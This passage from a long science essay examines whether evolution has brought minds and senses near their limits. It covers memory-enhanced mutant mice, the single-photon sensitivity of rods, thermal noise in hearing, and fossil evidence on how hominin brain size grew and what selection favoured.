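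Hills and Hertwig asked why no natural population seems to have this apparently trivial change. Pain may be part of the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found that the engineered mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to injections that cause inflammation. After one of these injections, the mice were more sensitive to touch on the first and third days, according to *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*. The extra NR2B was also present in two forebrain areas that process pain. The side effect may therefore come from the added gene's activity in those areas, and a change confined to memory areas might avoid it. Nobody knows how much the extra pain would have reduced the fitness of a wild mouse.

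In a second experiment, Tang's group put some mice in a box with toys, tunnels and a wheel for three hours a day over two weeks. Flinn reports that normal mice then did as well as the engineered ones on the fear tests, and that their NR2B levels rose by 250%. Part of the genetic gain may therefore have made up for dull cages. But this doesn't explain the whole gain. *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function* (2001) reports that engineered mice that had also used the box recognised objects for up to a week, compared with three days for those that had not.

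The original result has also been hard to reproduce. At Oxford, Hoon (2011) found in *The Effect of Manipulating the Expression of the NR2B Subunit* that engineered males tended to learn the hidden-platform task faster than normal males, while engineered females tended to learn it more slowly than normal females. In a second group of mice she found no difference, although tests confirmed that the engineered animals had extra NR2B. Other experiments have found better memory in older mice and in rats with extra NR2B, but Tsien co-authored those papers too.

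### Deleting genes to improve memory

Changing NR2B is only one of many ways to improve memory in mice. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) lists 47 genetic changes that did so, 26 of which involved deleting or disabling a gene. By the reasoning behind Algernon's Law, changes this simple should have spread long ago if they improved memory without drawbacks, unless better memory was of little use to mice. It is therefore hard to explain these mutants by saying that evolution has not had enough time to improve mouse memory.

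Several of the mutants have drawbacks. Lee describes mice that remembered fear better but took longer to learn that a place had become safe. Mice without the gene *Fkbp12* also remembered fear better, but they were worse at finding an escape platform that researchers had moved, and they buried marbles more repetitively. A memory that is hard to update could be dangerous for an animal whose food and predators move around. But deleting another gene, *Cdk5*, from the forebrains of adult mice improved both their memory and their ability to learn a new platform position.

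Research on NMDA receptors suggests one reason for a loss of flexibility. Neurons need to weaken some connections as well as strengthen others. In *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* (2014), researchers compared mice with differently built receptors and found that stronger connections improved memory only when the ability to weaken connections was intact. They proposed that weakening irrelevant connections reduces noise. If so, strengthening connections would help only up to a point, as attention does in Hills and Hertwig's model.

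The list of mutants has two weaknesses as evidence for trade-offs. Researchers are more likely to publish a striking improvement than a null result, so some of the gains may be chance. Many of these genes also work outside the brain, where losing them could cause harm unrelated to memory. That harm would still stop the mutation from spreading, but it would not mean that better memory is inherently harmful.

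### Could a mind be better at everything?

Hills and Hertwig concluded that a "supermind", with better cognition in every domain, was possible but "extremely unlikely". Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter* quotes an email in which Hills defended this view when its writer asked him about the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over recent generations. He replied that most of the gains were in the lower half of the population and that smarter people did not seem to be getting smarter. If so, better schooling and nutrition may have brought people closer to what their brains could already do, but that would not show how far a differently built brain could go.

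The evidence from drugs has the same problem, because an upside-down U shows only that one setting of the brain is near its best value while everything else stays the same. In the attention model, no change in persistence can raise the payoff above 0.104 per second. But if a redesigned brain could switch goals in 2.5 seconds instead of 5, the best payoff would rise by about half. A drug that acts on one chemical throughout the brain can move a person along the curve, but raising the curve requires other changes.

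Differences between people also cast doubt on the idea that improving one mental ability usually worsens another, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Trade-offs could still exist. People with more money often spend more on both houses and cars, even though they can spend each pound only once, and some brains may similarly have more resources for every ability because of better health or fewer harmful mutations. But then a mind that is better at everything is unlikely only if nothing can increase the total resources, and neither the drug trials nor the mouse experiments show that.

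## The eye and the ear: senses close to physical limits

Drug trials and mouse experiments can't show whether thinking has a hard ceiling, partly because nobody knows where the ceiling would be. For some senses, physicists can calculate it. Light comes in packets called photons, and no eye can respond to less than one. Heat keeps every molecule moving at random, and these movements hide any signal that is faint enough. The human eye and ear come close enough to these limits to show what an evolved ability looks like near a hard ceiling.

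### Counting photons

Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne measured the faintest flash a person can see in *Energy, Quanta, and Vision* (1942). They let observers adapt to the dark, then projected brief blue-green flashes onto a small patch of the retina rich in rods, the cells responsible for night vision. Flashes that observers saw 60% of the time delivered between 54 and 148 photons to the front of the eye, depending on the person.

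The cornea reflects 4% of those photons, the lens and fluids of the eye absorb about half, and at least 80% of the rest pass through the retina without being absorbed. That leaves about a tenth (0.96 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 5 to 14 photons, for the retina to absorb.

Because it is hard to measure these losses accurately, Hecht and colleagues also used a method that does not depend on them. Photons arrive at random, so a flash that delivers six photons to the rods on average will sometimes deliver three and sometimes nine. Suppose a person sees the flash whenever the rods absorb at least θ photons. If the average number absorbed is *a*, the chance of seeing the flash is

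P(seeing) = Σ e^(−a) aⁿ / n!, summed over every n from θ upwards

The number of photons needed to see a flash, θ, determines how abruptly flashes become visible as they get brighter. If one photon were enough, a flash would have to be 22 times brighter to be seen nine times in ten instead of one time in ten. If six were needed, it would have to be only about three times brighter. Losses in the eye don't affect this ratio, because they reduce dim and bright flashes by the same proportion. Rieke and Baylor (1998), in *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina*, report that the observers' results matched thresholds of 5 to 7 photons.

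The flash fell on about 500 rods. If six photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any two hit the same rod is about 3%. Hecht and colleagues therefore concluded that a rod must respond to a single photon. More than 30 years later, Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau confirmed this by recording the electrical responses of individual toad rods.

### Noise in the dark

A rod can respond to one photon, yet people need five or more to see a flash. To explain this, the vision scientist Horace Barlow proposed in the 1950s that the eye produces false signals, which he called "dark light". A photon triggers a rod by changing the shape of a pigment molecule called rhodopsin, and heat in the molecule occasionally causes the same change. The rod responds identically in both cases, so no later stage of the visual system can tell a false signal from a real one.

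According to Rieke and Baylor, a human rod produces a false signal about once every 90 seconds. A rod contains about 100 million rhodopsin molecules, so each molecule misfires only about once in 300 years. But the 500 rods under the flash produce between five and six false signals a second. Each response lasts about 0.3 seconds, so at any moment an average of 1.7 false signals are present. By this rough calculation, someone who reported a flash whenever two signals were present would be wrong about half the time in complete darkness, while someone who waited for six would be wrong less than 1% of the time. In a similar experiment in 1946, H. A. van der Velden found a threshold of only two photons, but his observers also reported more flashes that had not happened.

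Selection has greatly reduced this noise. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a review of research since Hecht's experiment, explains that the light-sensitive part of rhodopsin misfires about 1,000 times more often in detergent than inside its protein. At that rate, each rod would produce at least six false signals a second, and night vision would be impossible. Frogs and nocturnal geckos have unusual rods whose pigments evolved from those of cones, the cells used in daylight. *Convergent mechanism underlying the acquisition of vertebrate scotopic vision* (2024) reports that these pigments independently became almost as stable as rhodopsin. Because this happened in separate lineages, selection is a more likely explanation than luck.

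The remaining noise is hard to remove without losing something else. *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors* found that mice with half the normal rhodopsin had half as many false signals, but a rod with less rhodopsin catches fewer photons. A cooler eye would have less noise but respond more slowly. Rods also have a constant low-level electrical noise from an enzyme that switches on at random. Field and Sampath (2017), in *Behavioural and physiological limits to vision in mammals*, suggest that selection has not reduced this noise because a less active enzyme would make the rod recover more slowly after each photon. Rod vision is already so slow that it can follow only two to four flickers a second.

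### Can a person see one photon?

A rod's response to one photon might still fade before it reaches awareness. Ordinary light sources can't be used to test this, because a flash that averages one photon sometimes contains two. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, avoided the problem by using a crystal that occasionally splits an ultraviolet photon into a pair. When a camera detected exactly one photon of a pair, the researchers knew that only the other could reach the eye.

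Three men in their twenties sat in a dark chamber and heard two beeps 0.8 seconds apart, one of which came with a possible photon. They guessed which beep the photon came with and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 counted as single-photon trials, and the men were right in 51.6% of these. Guessing alone would produce a score that high about 5% of the time. In the 242 trials where they were most confident, they were right 60% of the time, which guessing would very rarely produce.

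Even someone who could see single photons would have scored barely above 50% in this experiment. About a fifth of the twin photons reached the eye, and the eye turned perhaps 30% of those into a signal, so only about 6% of the trials could have contained anything to see. A perfect observer would have scored about 53%. But the evidence is thin. The main result narrowly missed statistical significance, no volunteer's score was significant by itself, and the strongest finding comes from a small group of trials. When the researchers added trials with ordinary light that averaged one photon, the combined result became significant.

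Later work on the retina conflicts with Tinsley's finding that people can detect a single photon. In *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) compared what people saw with the signals primate retinas sent under closely matched conditions. They found that people at the limit of vision rely on the retina's ON pathway, which signals increases in light, and that processing in this pathway prevents them from perceiving single photons. In exchange, the retina encodes differences in brightness more accurately. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) still presents Tinsley's result as established, while *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments* (2025) proposes more careful ways to aim faint flashes at the retina. Individual rods can detect single photons, but whether a person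 can perceive one remains unsettled.

Even rods are not perfect detectors. Rieke and Baylor estimate that a little over 25% of the photons that reach the retina produce a response, compared with 75% for a camera chip of the 1990s, but the chip produced about 80 times as many false signals per pixel. Sensitivity also varies between people. In *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, people needed between 181 and 3,051 photons at the eye to see half the flashes, although the person with the highest threshold complained of tired eyes.

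Frogs can see colour in dimmer light than humans can. Humans have one kind of rod and see no colour by starlight, while frogs have two kinds. *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination at the absolute visual threshold* (2017) found that frogs could distinguish green from blue in about the dimmest light they could see.

### How sharp an eye can be

Sharpness has a different physical limit. Diffraction spreads light out as it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small blur. The angle of the blur is roughly λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the lens, so wider lenses give sharper images.

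Insects face this limit in an awkward form. A bee's compound eye is a dome covered with thousands of tiny lenses called facets, each pointing in a slightly different direction and contributing roughly one dot to the image. On a dome of radius R, neighbouring facets point in directions that differ by an angle of D/R. Narrow facets pack the dots more closely, but each dot becomes more blurred. Wide facets reduce the blur but leave fewer dots. If the two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, the best facet width is

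D = √(λR)

For green light, with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres, and an eye with a radius of 2 millimetres, the best width is about 32 micrometres:

| Facet width (micrometres) | Angle between facets | Blur from diffraction | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3° | 2.9° | 2.9° |
| 20 | 0.6° | 1.4° | 1.5° |
| 32 | 0.9° | 0.9° | 1.3° |
| 50 | 1.4° | 0.6° | 1.5° |
| 100 | 2.9° | 0.3° | 2.9° |

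A honeybee's facets are around 20 micrometres wide, so on these figures its eye is only about 20% less sharp than the best possible. The formula also predicts that an eye four times larger should have facets twice as wide. In 1952 Barlow measured the eyes of bees, wasps and related insects of different sizes, and found that facet width grew roughly with the square root of eye size. The match isn't exact in every species. For example, insects that fly at dusk do better with facets wider than the formula gives, because wider facets collect more light.

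Bees' eyes are therefore close to the best possible compound eye, but compound eyes see fine detail poorly. To see as sharply as a person does at the centre of gaze, about a sixtieth of a degree, an insect would need facets 1.7 millimetres wide on a dome with a radius of about 6 metres. The human eye avoids this problem by using a single lens for every direction. No series of small changes to facet width would turn a compound eye into a single-lens eye, so the compound eye is a local optimum, close to a physical limit that applies to its design but not to eyes in general.

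Human sight could be sharper. With a pupil 3 millimetres wide, diffraction would allow a person to make out stripes about half a minute of arc apart (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), but people with excellent sight manage only about one minute. Eagles have larger pupils and more tightly packed light-sensitive cells, and make out detail roughly twice as fine as humans can.

### Hearing and thermal noise

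The ear detects movements so small that it is surprising that random molecular motion doesn't hide them. Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025), in *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*, examined this and other popular claims about hearing. At the faintest audible sounds, the human eardrum moves by about a picometre, a hundredth of a hydrogen atom's diameter. They estimate that such a sound delivers about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to the ear before a person hears it, similar to the energy of Hecht's dimmest flashes.

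Cells in the inner ear turn this motion into electrical signals. Each has a tuft of tiny bristles called a hair bundle, which bends when sound moves the fluid and tissue around it. The bundle behaves like a small spring that surrounding molecules constantly knock about. If its stiffness is κ, the typical size of this random motion is

x = √(k_B T / κ)

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The biophysicist William Bialek took the stiffness to be at most about 0.001 newtons per metre, which gives a random motion of about 2 nanometres. Bergevin and colleagues report measurements of 3 to 4 nanometres in hair bundles from bullfrogs and turtles. At the threshold of hearing, the membrane that carries the hair cells moves by only about 0.1 nanometres. On these figures, the ear detects a signal more than ten times smaller than the noise.

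The ear can detect movements smaller than the random motion around them by averaging many measurements. Random motions tend to cancel in the average, so the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements. Combining 400 of them would reduce a noise of 2 nanometres to 0.1 nanometres. The ear can collect these measurements over a fraction of a second and from many hair cells at once.

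Bergevin and colleagues rate the claim that the ear detects signals below the thermal noise as "unclear", partly because nobody has measured the random motion of hair bundles in a living mammal's ear. Bialek's calculation also treats the bundle as a passive spring, although the ear uses energy to amplify faint sounds. The noise of a single bundle does not set the limit for an ear with thousands of hair cells. Bergevin and colleagues also caution that Bialek's earlier claim, that hearing reaches a limit set by quantum mechanics, turned out to be wrong.

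Newer experiments may help to fill the gap. *Hearing machines*, a 2026 article from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describes research suggesting that hair bundles can act as amplifiers and heaters as well as sensors, so a passive spring is probably too simple a model. In 2025 James Hudspeth's team kept a sliver of a mammal's cochlea, the part of the inner ear that contains the hair cells, working outside the body. This lets researchers watch the first steps of hearing directly, according to Rockefeller University's *Researchers keep a mammalian cochlea alive outside the body*. For now it is safer to say that the ear works within the range where thermal noise matters than that it has reached a limit.

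Some senses fall far short of their physical limits. *Cell sensing* (2026) calculates that a cell limited only by random fluctuations in heat could measure temperature to one part in a million in less than a microsecond. Cells do far worse because they sense temperature through noisy counts of molecules. In other cases, a physical limit rules out a way of sensing. One theory is that birds detect the Earth's magnetic field through voltages of around 10 nanovolts, produced in the inner ear as they move through the field. *Signals too small to sense* (2026) finds that thermal noise would be about 37 nanovolts even if the ear responded only to a band of frequencies one hertz wide. Birds do sense the field, so they probably do it some other way.

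### Why reasoning is a different case

Rods give the best evidence that selection can take a biological system to a physical limit, and they evolved under unusually favourable conditions. An animal that hunts or hides at night benefits a little from each extra photon it detects and each false signal it avoids, so selection could reward every small improvement. Selection also had hundreds of millions of years to do so, because vertebrates had rods long before there were mammals.

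This gives some support to the idea that human thinking is also near a limit. Brains consist of the same kind of cells as retinas, and those cells can evidently work precisely. Rieke and Baylor note that the noise inferred from people's mistakes is within a factor of two of the noise in the rods, which would leave little room for errors added by the brain. Field and Sampath are more cautious, since a wide range of noise levels fits the behavioural data equally well. Some judgements that involve more than detecting light may also be close to optimal. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* (2025) extends Hecht's approach to judging depth with two eyes, and finds that variation in the images themselves increasingly limits performance. In tasks like this, researchers can calculate how much information the images contain and compare people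 with an ideal observer.

General reasoning has no equivalent of the single photon, so researchers can't say how far people are from the best possible performance at planning a hunt or understanding a stranger's motives. The benefits of better reasoning may also be less gradual. Detecting 1% more photons helps a little on any dark night, but someone who can follow a chain of reasoning for four steps may gain nothing from a fifth if the problem takes six. Vision is also ancient, while human brain size tripled in only a few million years after our ancestors separated from those of other apes, so selection had perhaps a hundredth as long to improve general reasoning as it had to improve rods.

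The success of the eye is therefore weak evidence for a hard ceiling on reasoning, and it is entirely possible that evolution had not finished improving human reasoning. Rhodopsin may be close to its limit, but the eye as a whole is a compromise between sensitivity, speed and contrast, and some of its limits depend on its size. A telescope with a mirror 10 metres wide collects about two million times as much light as a fully open human pupil, without breaking any law of optics. Similarly, even if reasoning were as refined as vision, a brain made of nearly perfect parts could still be at a local optimum, with smarter designs available to anything that could be larger or work differently.

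## The fossil record of brain growth and what selection favoured

Skulls show how the human brain grew during the few million years that selection had to enlarge it. The inside of a skull fits closely around the brain, so researchers estimate brain volume by lowering a cast of the cavity into water or by scanning the skull. The two methods can give different results. A skull from Ngawi in Java measured 870 millilitres in water and 959 in a scan (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*).

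### From 450 to 1,500 millilitres

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Tattersall and colleagues list these average volumes, which compare with about 405 millilitres for a chimpanzee:

| Hominin | Approximate age of the fossils (years) | Average volume (ml) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
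| *Homo ergaster*, East Africa | 1.6 to 1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 50,000 to 12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 | over 500 |

Brain growth came in bursts. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls. Brain volume changed little between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, grew until about 1.5 million years ago, and then changed little again until about 700,000 years ago. A second period of growth lasted until about 10,000 years ago, and volume has fallen slightly since. These dates are approximate because the age of a typical skull is uncertain by about 100,000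 years.

Brains in our lineage may have stopped getting larger much earlier than 10,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues give brain volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 millilitres for two skulls about 300,000 years old from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which may belong to early members of our species, and about 1,450 for a skull about 160,000 years old from Herto in Ethiopia. All three are larger than today's average. Three skulls are too few to date the end of this growth, but they suggest that most of it had happened by 300,000 years ago.

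### Growth within species or between them

Each species might have evolved larger brains during its existence, because individuals with larger brains left more children. Or brain size might have stayed the same within each species and jumped when a new one appeared. In that case, competition between species could have driven the trend, with larger-brained species outlasting the others.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested these possibilities with 285 skulls. They split each skull's date into two numbers, the average date of its species and how much earlier or later the skull was than that average. The skull's distance from the average would predict brain volume well if brains grew gradually within species, while the average date would predict it well if brain size jumped between species. To allow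 for uncertain dates, body weights, species labels and family trees, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data.

Later skulls had larger brains than earlier skulls of the same species, after allowing for body size. Neither the average date of a species nor the number of times its lineage had split made a significant difference. Brains grew slowly in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* and faster in later ones, with Neanderthals the fastest. The weakest part of the analysis is body weight, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no estimate. Püschel and colleagues filled most of these gaps with random values from the range for the species. Random weights could hide a link between brain and body size within a species, so some of the brain growth might be due to larger bodies. But they got the same result when they filled the gaps a different way, and brain and body size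 are only weakly related within living primate species too.

Tattersall and colleagues concluded instead that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. In Africa they found no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, then a leap when *Homo heidelbergensis* appeared. Part of this disagreement is about which skulls belong to which species. Skulls from Java average 917 millilitres at Sangiran (1.3 to 1.0 million years ago), 986 at Sambungmacan (perhaps 500,000 years ago) and 1,148 at Ngandong (about 110,000 years ago). If they all belong to *Homo erectus*, brains grew within that species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, much of this growth was a jump between species. Püschel and colleagues allowed for this by moving doubtful skulls between species and merging some species altogether, and their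 result held. Growth within species is therefore the better supported account, and ordinary selection between individuals could have produced it.

### What selection leaves in the record

Directional selection, stabilizing selection and random change leave different patterns in a series of skulls. Under steady directional selection, the difference in brain size between two dates grows in proportion to the time between them. If changes are random in direction, many cancel out, and the typical difference grows only with the square root of time, so it is 10 times as large over an interval 100 times as long. If stabilizing selection holds brain size near one value, the difference hardly grows at all.

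Gingerich compared brain size between every pair of dates in his series. The differences grew more slowly with time than random change would produce, which suggests stabilizing selection. When he grouped the skulls into 100,000-year periods, to match the precision of their dates, he found the alternation of stability and directional growth described above. With 200,000-year periods, the stable phases looked random. Grouping averages out short reversals, so it makes any trend look more directional. The 100,000-year grouping is reasonable, but his four phases depend on it.

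Brains have twice stayed about the same size for long periods and then grown much larger. They stayed near 450 millilitres for over a million years, and later stayed mostly between 800 and 1,100 for another 800,000. The present plateau could therefore be another pause rather than a ceiling. The average is also well below the largest volume a skull can hold, since the late Ice Age skulls in the table range up to 1,775 millilitres.

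A single constant pressure doesn't explain the growth phases either, because Püschel and colleagues found that rates differed between species. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found that brain size relative to body size grew at an accelerating rate. A model with both acceleration and a steady upward trend fitted best, but it scored only 1.5 points better than one with acceleration alone, and differences under 2 are usually considered inconclusive.

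### How weak was the selection?

Bostrom and colleagues quote a selection differential (the *S* in the breeder's equation) of 0.0004 per generation for human brain weight during the Pleistocene, about 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago. The figure comes from a genetics textbook by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Walter Bodmer. Bostrom and colleagues do not give its units, but researchers usually express selection differentials in standard deviations. If this one is too, parents' brains were on average about 0.05 millilitres, roughly a drop of water, larger than the population average.

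Gingerich's long-run rate of 0.00011 standard deviations per generation measures the change in average brain size from one generation to the next, or *R*. It agrees with the 0.0004 figure if the heritability of brain size was about 0.28, since 0.28 × 0.0004 is about 0.00011. But this is a weak check, because both figures depend on how much brains grew over the whole period. Neither measures selection in any particular generation.

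A tiny average rate of growth can come from constant weak selection or from stronger selection that kept changing direction. Gingerich estimated that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, close to the rate in living wild populations. Much of that may be noise from small samples, and the estimate drops to 0.003 after grouping and smoothing. Even at this lower rate, the 13 standard deviations of growth since 3.2 million years ago could have happened in little more than 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years. Growth took about 30 times as long, so brain size probably stayed near a value that suited current conditions for most of that time, and rose when conditions changed. This fits a shifting local optimum better than slow, steady growth, which would not have stalled for a million years.

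### Racing against rivals

Relative selection is hard to identify from skulls, because competition between rivals also makes brains grow and then stop growing. In the social arms race that the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and others have described since the 1970s, being harder to cheat and better at building alliances helps only until everyone else catches up.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a race ends. Let *x* be a person's cleverness and *m* the average cleverness of the people around them, and suppose that

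surviving children = 2.5 + 0.1(x − m) − 0.01x²

The middle term is the benefit of outdoing others, and the last term is the reduction in children caused by having a larger brain. When everyone is at 0, each person has 2.5 children. Anyone slightly cleverer has more children, so average cleverness rises. One more unit always adds 0.1 children through the middle term, while the loss from one more unit grows as 0.02x, so the average stops rising at 5, where the two are equal. Everyone is then equally clever and has 2.25 children instead of 2.5, but a person who went back to 0 would have only 2.0.

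This race could make people cleverer than is best for them as a group. It still stops because of the brain's disadvantages, not because of a hard ceiling. If those disadvantages were halved, the race would continue to 10.

Sexual selection is a similar race for mates. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of peahens, which prefer males with splendid tails because only a healthy male can grow one. Peacocks as a species would probably do better with a less burdensome signal, but a male that grew a plain tail would leave few offspring. Perhaps wit and language advertised good genes in the same way. However, when only one sex chooses, the other usually evolves a much more exaggerated trait, and men's and women's brains differ only slightly in average volume. In *The Placental Steroid Hypothesis of Human Brain Evolution*, Tsompanidis, Burton and colleagues (2025) stress that the sexes overlap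 greatly and argue that more of the relevant adaptations are in female physiology. This counts against an explanation in which only women chose clever partners, but not against one in which both sexes did.

Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions about social competition from the timing of brain growth. Tattersall and colleagues argue that such competition should have produced smooth growth, so they look for a cause outside the group. Püschel and colleagues think accelerating growth fits a feedback loop in which larger brains led to more complex social life, culture and technology, which in turn favoured larger brains. Neither argument is strong, because even growth driven by social competition would be irregular, stalling whenever food was too scarce to support larger brains and resuming when it became more plentiful.

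### Modelling what brains were for

Another approach is to calculate what size of brain would have paid for itself under different conditions. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, modelled a female who divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. Most of the energy costs came from published measurements. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, and she uses her skills to obtain more energy by meeting four kinds of challenge:

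- **Ecological:** she gets food on her own.
- **Cooperative:** she and a partner get food together.
- **Competition between individuals:** she tries to outdo one rival.
- **Competition between groups:** she and a partner try to outdo two rivals.

González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of challenges and calculated the adult brain and body that would evolve under each. The mix that came closest to modern women was about 60% ecological, 30% cooperative, 10% between groups and almost none between individuals. It gave a brain of 1.28 kilograms, against a real average of 1.31. These percentages describe how often each challenge came up, not how much brain growth it caused. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because a woman who can rely on her partner's skills has less need of her own.

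Competition between individuals sometimes produced larger brains, but with bodies smaller than those of humans. When competition was more common, skilled rivals made energy so hard to get that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and the best strategy was to reproduce early. Some of the simulated arms races made brain size rise and fall in cycles, and others ended with no investment in brains. In the equation above, rivals never take away the food that fuels the brain, so the arms race settles at a stable level.

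The anthropologist Richard McElreath explained the difference between competitive and ecological challenges in a commentary, *Sizing up human brain evolution* (2018). When people compete, each improvement in skill brings less benefit because rivals improve too, but a nut doesn't become harder to crack as people get better at cracking it. He praised the method but pointed out that some results depend on details such as how skill turns into reproductive success, and that few data exist on how quickly skills grow with age. The model also applies only to humans, so it does not explain why other animals facing hard ecological problems kept small brains.

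In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only if further learning kept bringing fairly large returns. They suggest that culture, through teaching and language, made this possible, since a child surrounded by skilled adults always has more to learn. But the model does not include culture, and McElreath called the connection speculative.

The near-zero share for competition between individuals is also weak evidence about sexual selection, because the model includes only females and every challenge yields energy, which leaves out competition for mates. The result is better evidence against the idea that contests over food drove brain growth than against arms races in general.

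### Growth without direct selection on brain size

The 2018 analysis assumed that evolution had reached an equilibrium. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, simulated the path to equilibrium. He started with australopith-sized bodies and brains, then changed the conditions to those that had produced modern humans in the earlier model. Average adult brain weight rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms over some 300 steps, which he estimates could represent 3.4 million years.

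In this simulation, larger brains evolved because selection favoured females with more mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. A female's fertility depended only on her number of these follicles, and her chance of surviving was the same at every age, so selection never acted directly on brain size. But genes that put more energy into the brain during childhood gave her more skill and energy later in life, and therefore more follicles.

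Whether this removes selection for intelligence depends partly on what "selection" means. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) distinguishes direct selection, such as a farmer choosing cows for their milk, from total selection, which includes indirect effects through other traits. Early in the simulation, total selection favoured larger brains at every age because they led to more food and more children. This is roughly what Darwin meant when he argued that intelligence was useful. The lack of direct selection also follows from González-Forero's assumptions that fertility depends only on follicles and that survival is constant. If cleverer people were also better at avoiding predators, there would be direct selection on their skills.

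The simulation also makes the simplifying assumptions that females reproduce by cloning and that mutations are rare and have tiny effects. With one set of typical values, the model needed a population of 2.8 billion, which González-Forero calls unrealistic. When the simulation started from a different ancestral set of genes under the same conditions, brains disappeared. He concludes that the model shows why human brains could have reached their present size, but not why they actually did.

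In the simulation, brain growth stopped even though selection favoured more follicles to the end, because no available genetic change could provide them without a loss elsewhere in development. The stopping point is a local optimum, since nothing shows that a larger change would fail.

Some brain growth may not have needed genetic change at first. The 2026 review *Evolving a Field* discusses a proposal by the anthropologists Susan Antón and Christopher Kuzawa that gives an important role to plasticity, the ability of the same genes to produce different bodies in different conditions. González-Forero's simulation includes a similar effect. When he switched the conditions, brain and body size came close to those of *Homo habilis* before any genes had changed. The review also criticises many older accounts for working out after the fact which cultural practice must have required a larger brain.

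### Have brains shrunk?

The table shows a fall from 1,499 millilitres in the late Ice Age to 1,330 today. Tattersall and colleagues call this a 12.7% reduction, but they divided by the modern figure. Measured against the Ice Age figure, the reduction is 11.3%. They suggest that people began to think in symbols, probably after inventing language, and that this needed less brain tissue than older ways of thinking, but the idea cannot be tested from skulls.

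Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains shrank within the last 3,000 years. They proposed that people came to rely on shared knowledge and group decisions, so each person needed less brain tissue, and compared this with changes in the brains of social ants. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no reduction at any time since our species appeared. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last century or so, while very few came from the period when the shrinkage was said to have begun. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, and put the change within the last 5,000 to 3,000 years.

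The estimated fall in brain size depends heavily on which modern people researchers use for comparison. Gingerich cites a nineteenth-century sample of 906 brains whose average weight converts to 1,244 millilitres, 86 less than the modern average in the table. That gap is half the supposed shrinkage, although part of it may arise because the brain doesn't fill the whole skull. The late Ice Age average comes from only 29 skulls, and if these people had larger bodies than people today, some of the difference in brain size would be expected. A modest decline since the Ice Age seems likely, but its date and cause are uncertain.

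If brains did shrink, a hard ceiling would have trouble explaining it, because a ceiling would stop growth but not reverse it. The shrinkage would fit a local optimum that shifted towards smaller brains, perhaps because people no longer needed such large ones or could no longer get enough food to support them. It would not show that people had become less intelligent, and ancient DNA is better evidence about recent selection on thinking ability.

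### How far volume can stand for intelligence

The average human brain today is three times the size of an australopith's, a difference of about 11 standard deviations on Gingerich's proportional scale. Among living people, each standard deviation of brain size goes with 3.6 IQ points, so the increase would correspond to about 40 points. The older, higher correlation of 0.4 between brain size and IQ that Bostrom and colleagues cite would give about 65. Both figures seem far too small for the difference between an ape-like animal and a person. Either brain size matters much more over evolutionary time than it does between living people, or changes in the brain's internal organisation explain much of the difference.

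Two small-brained species suggest that the brain's organisation matters as well as its size, and that larger brains were not an advantage everywhere. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, was about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 millilitres, no larger than an australopith's. Yet it made sophisticated stone tools and may have been able to travel by sea, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres, when other hominins had brains more than twice as large.

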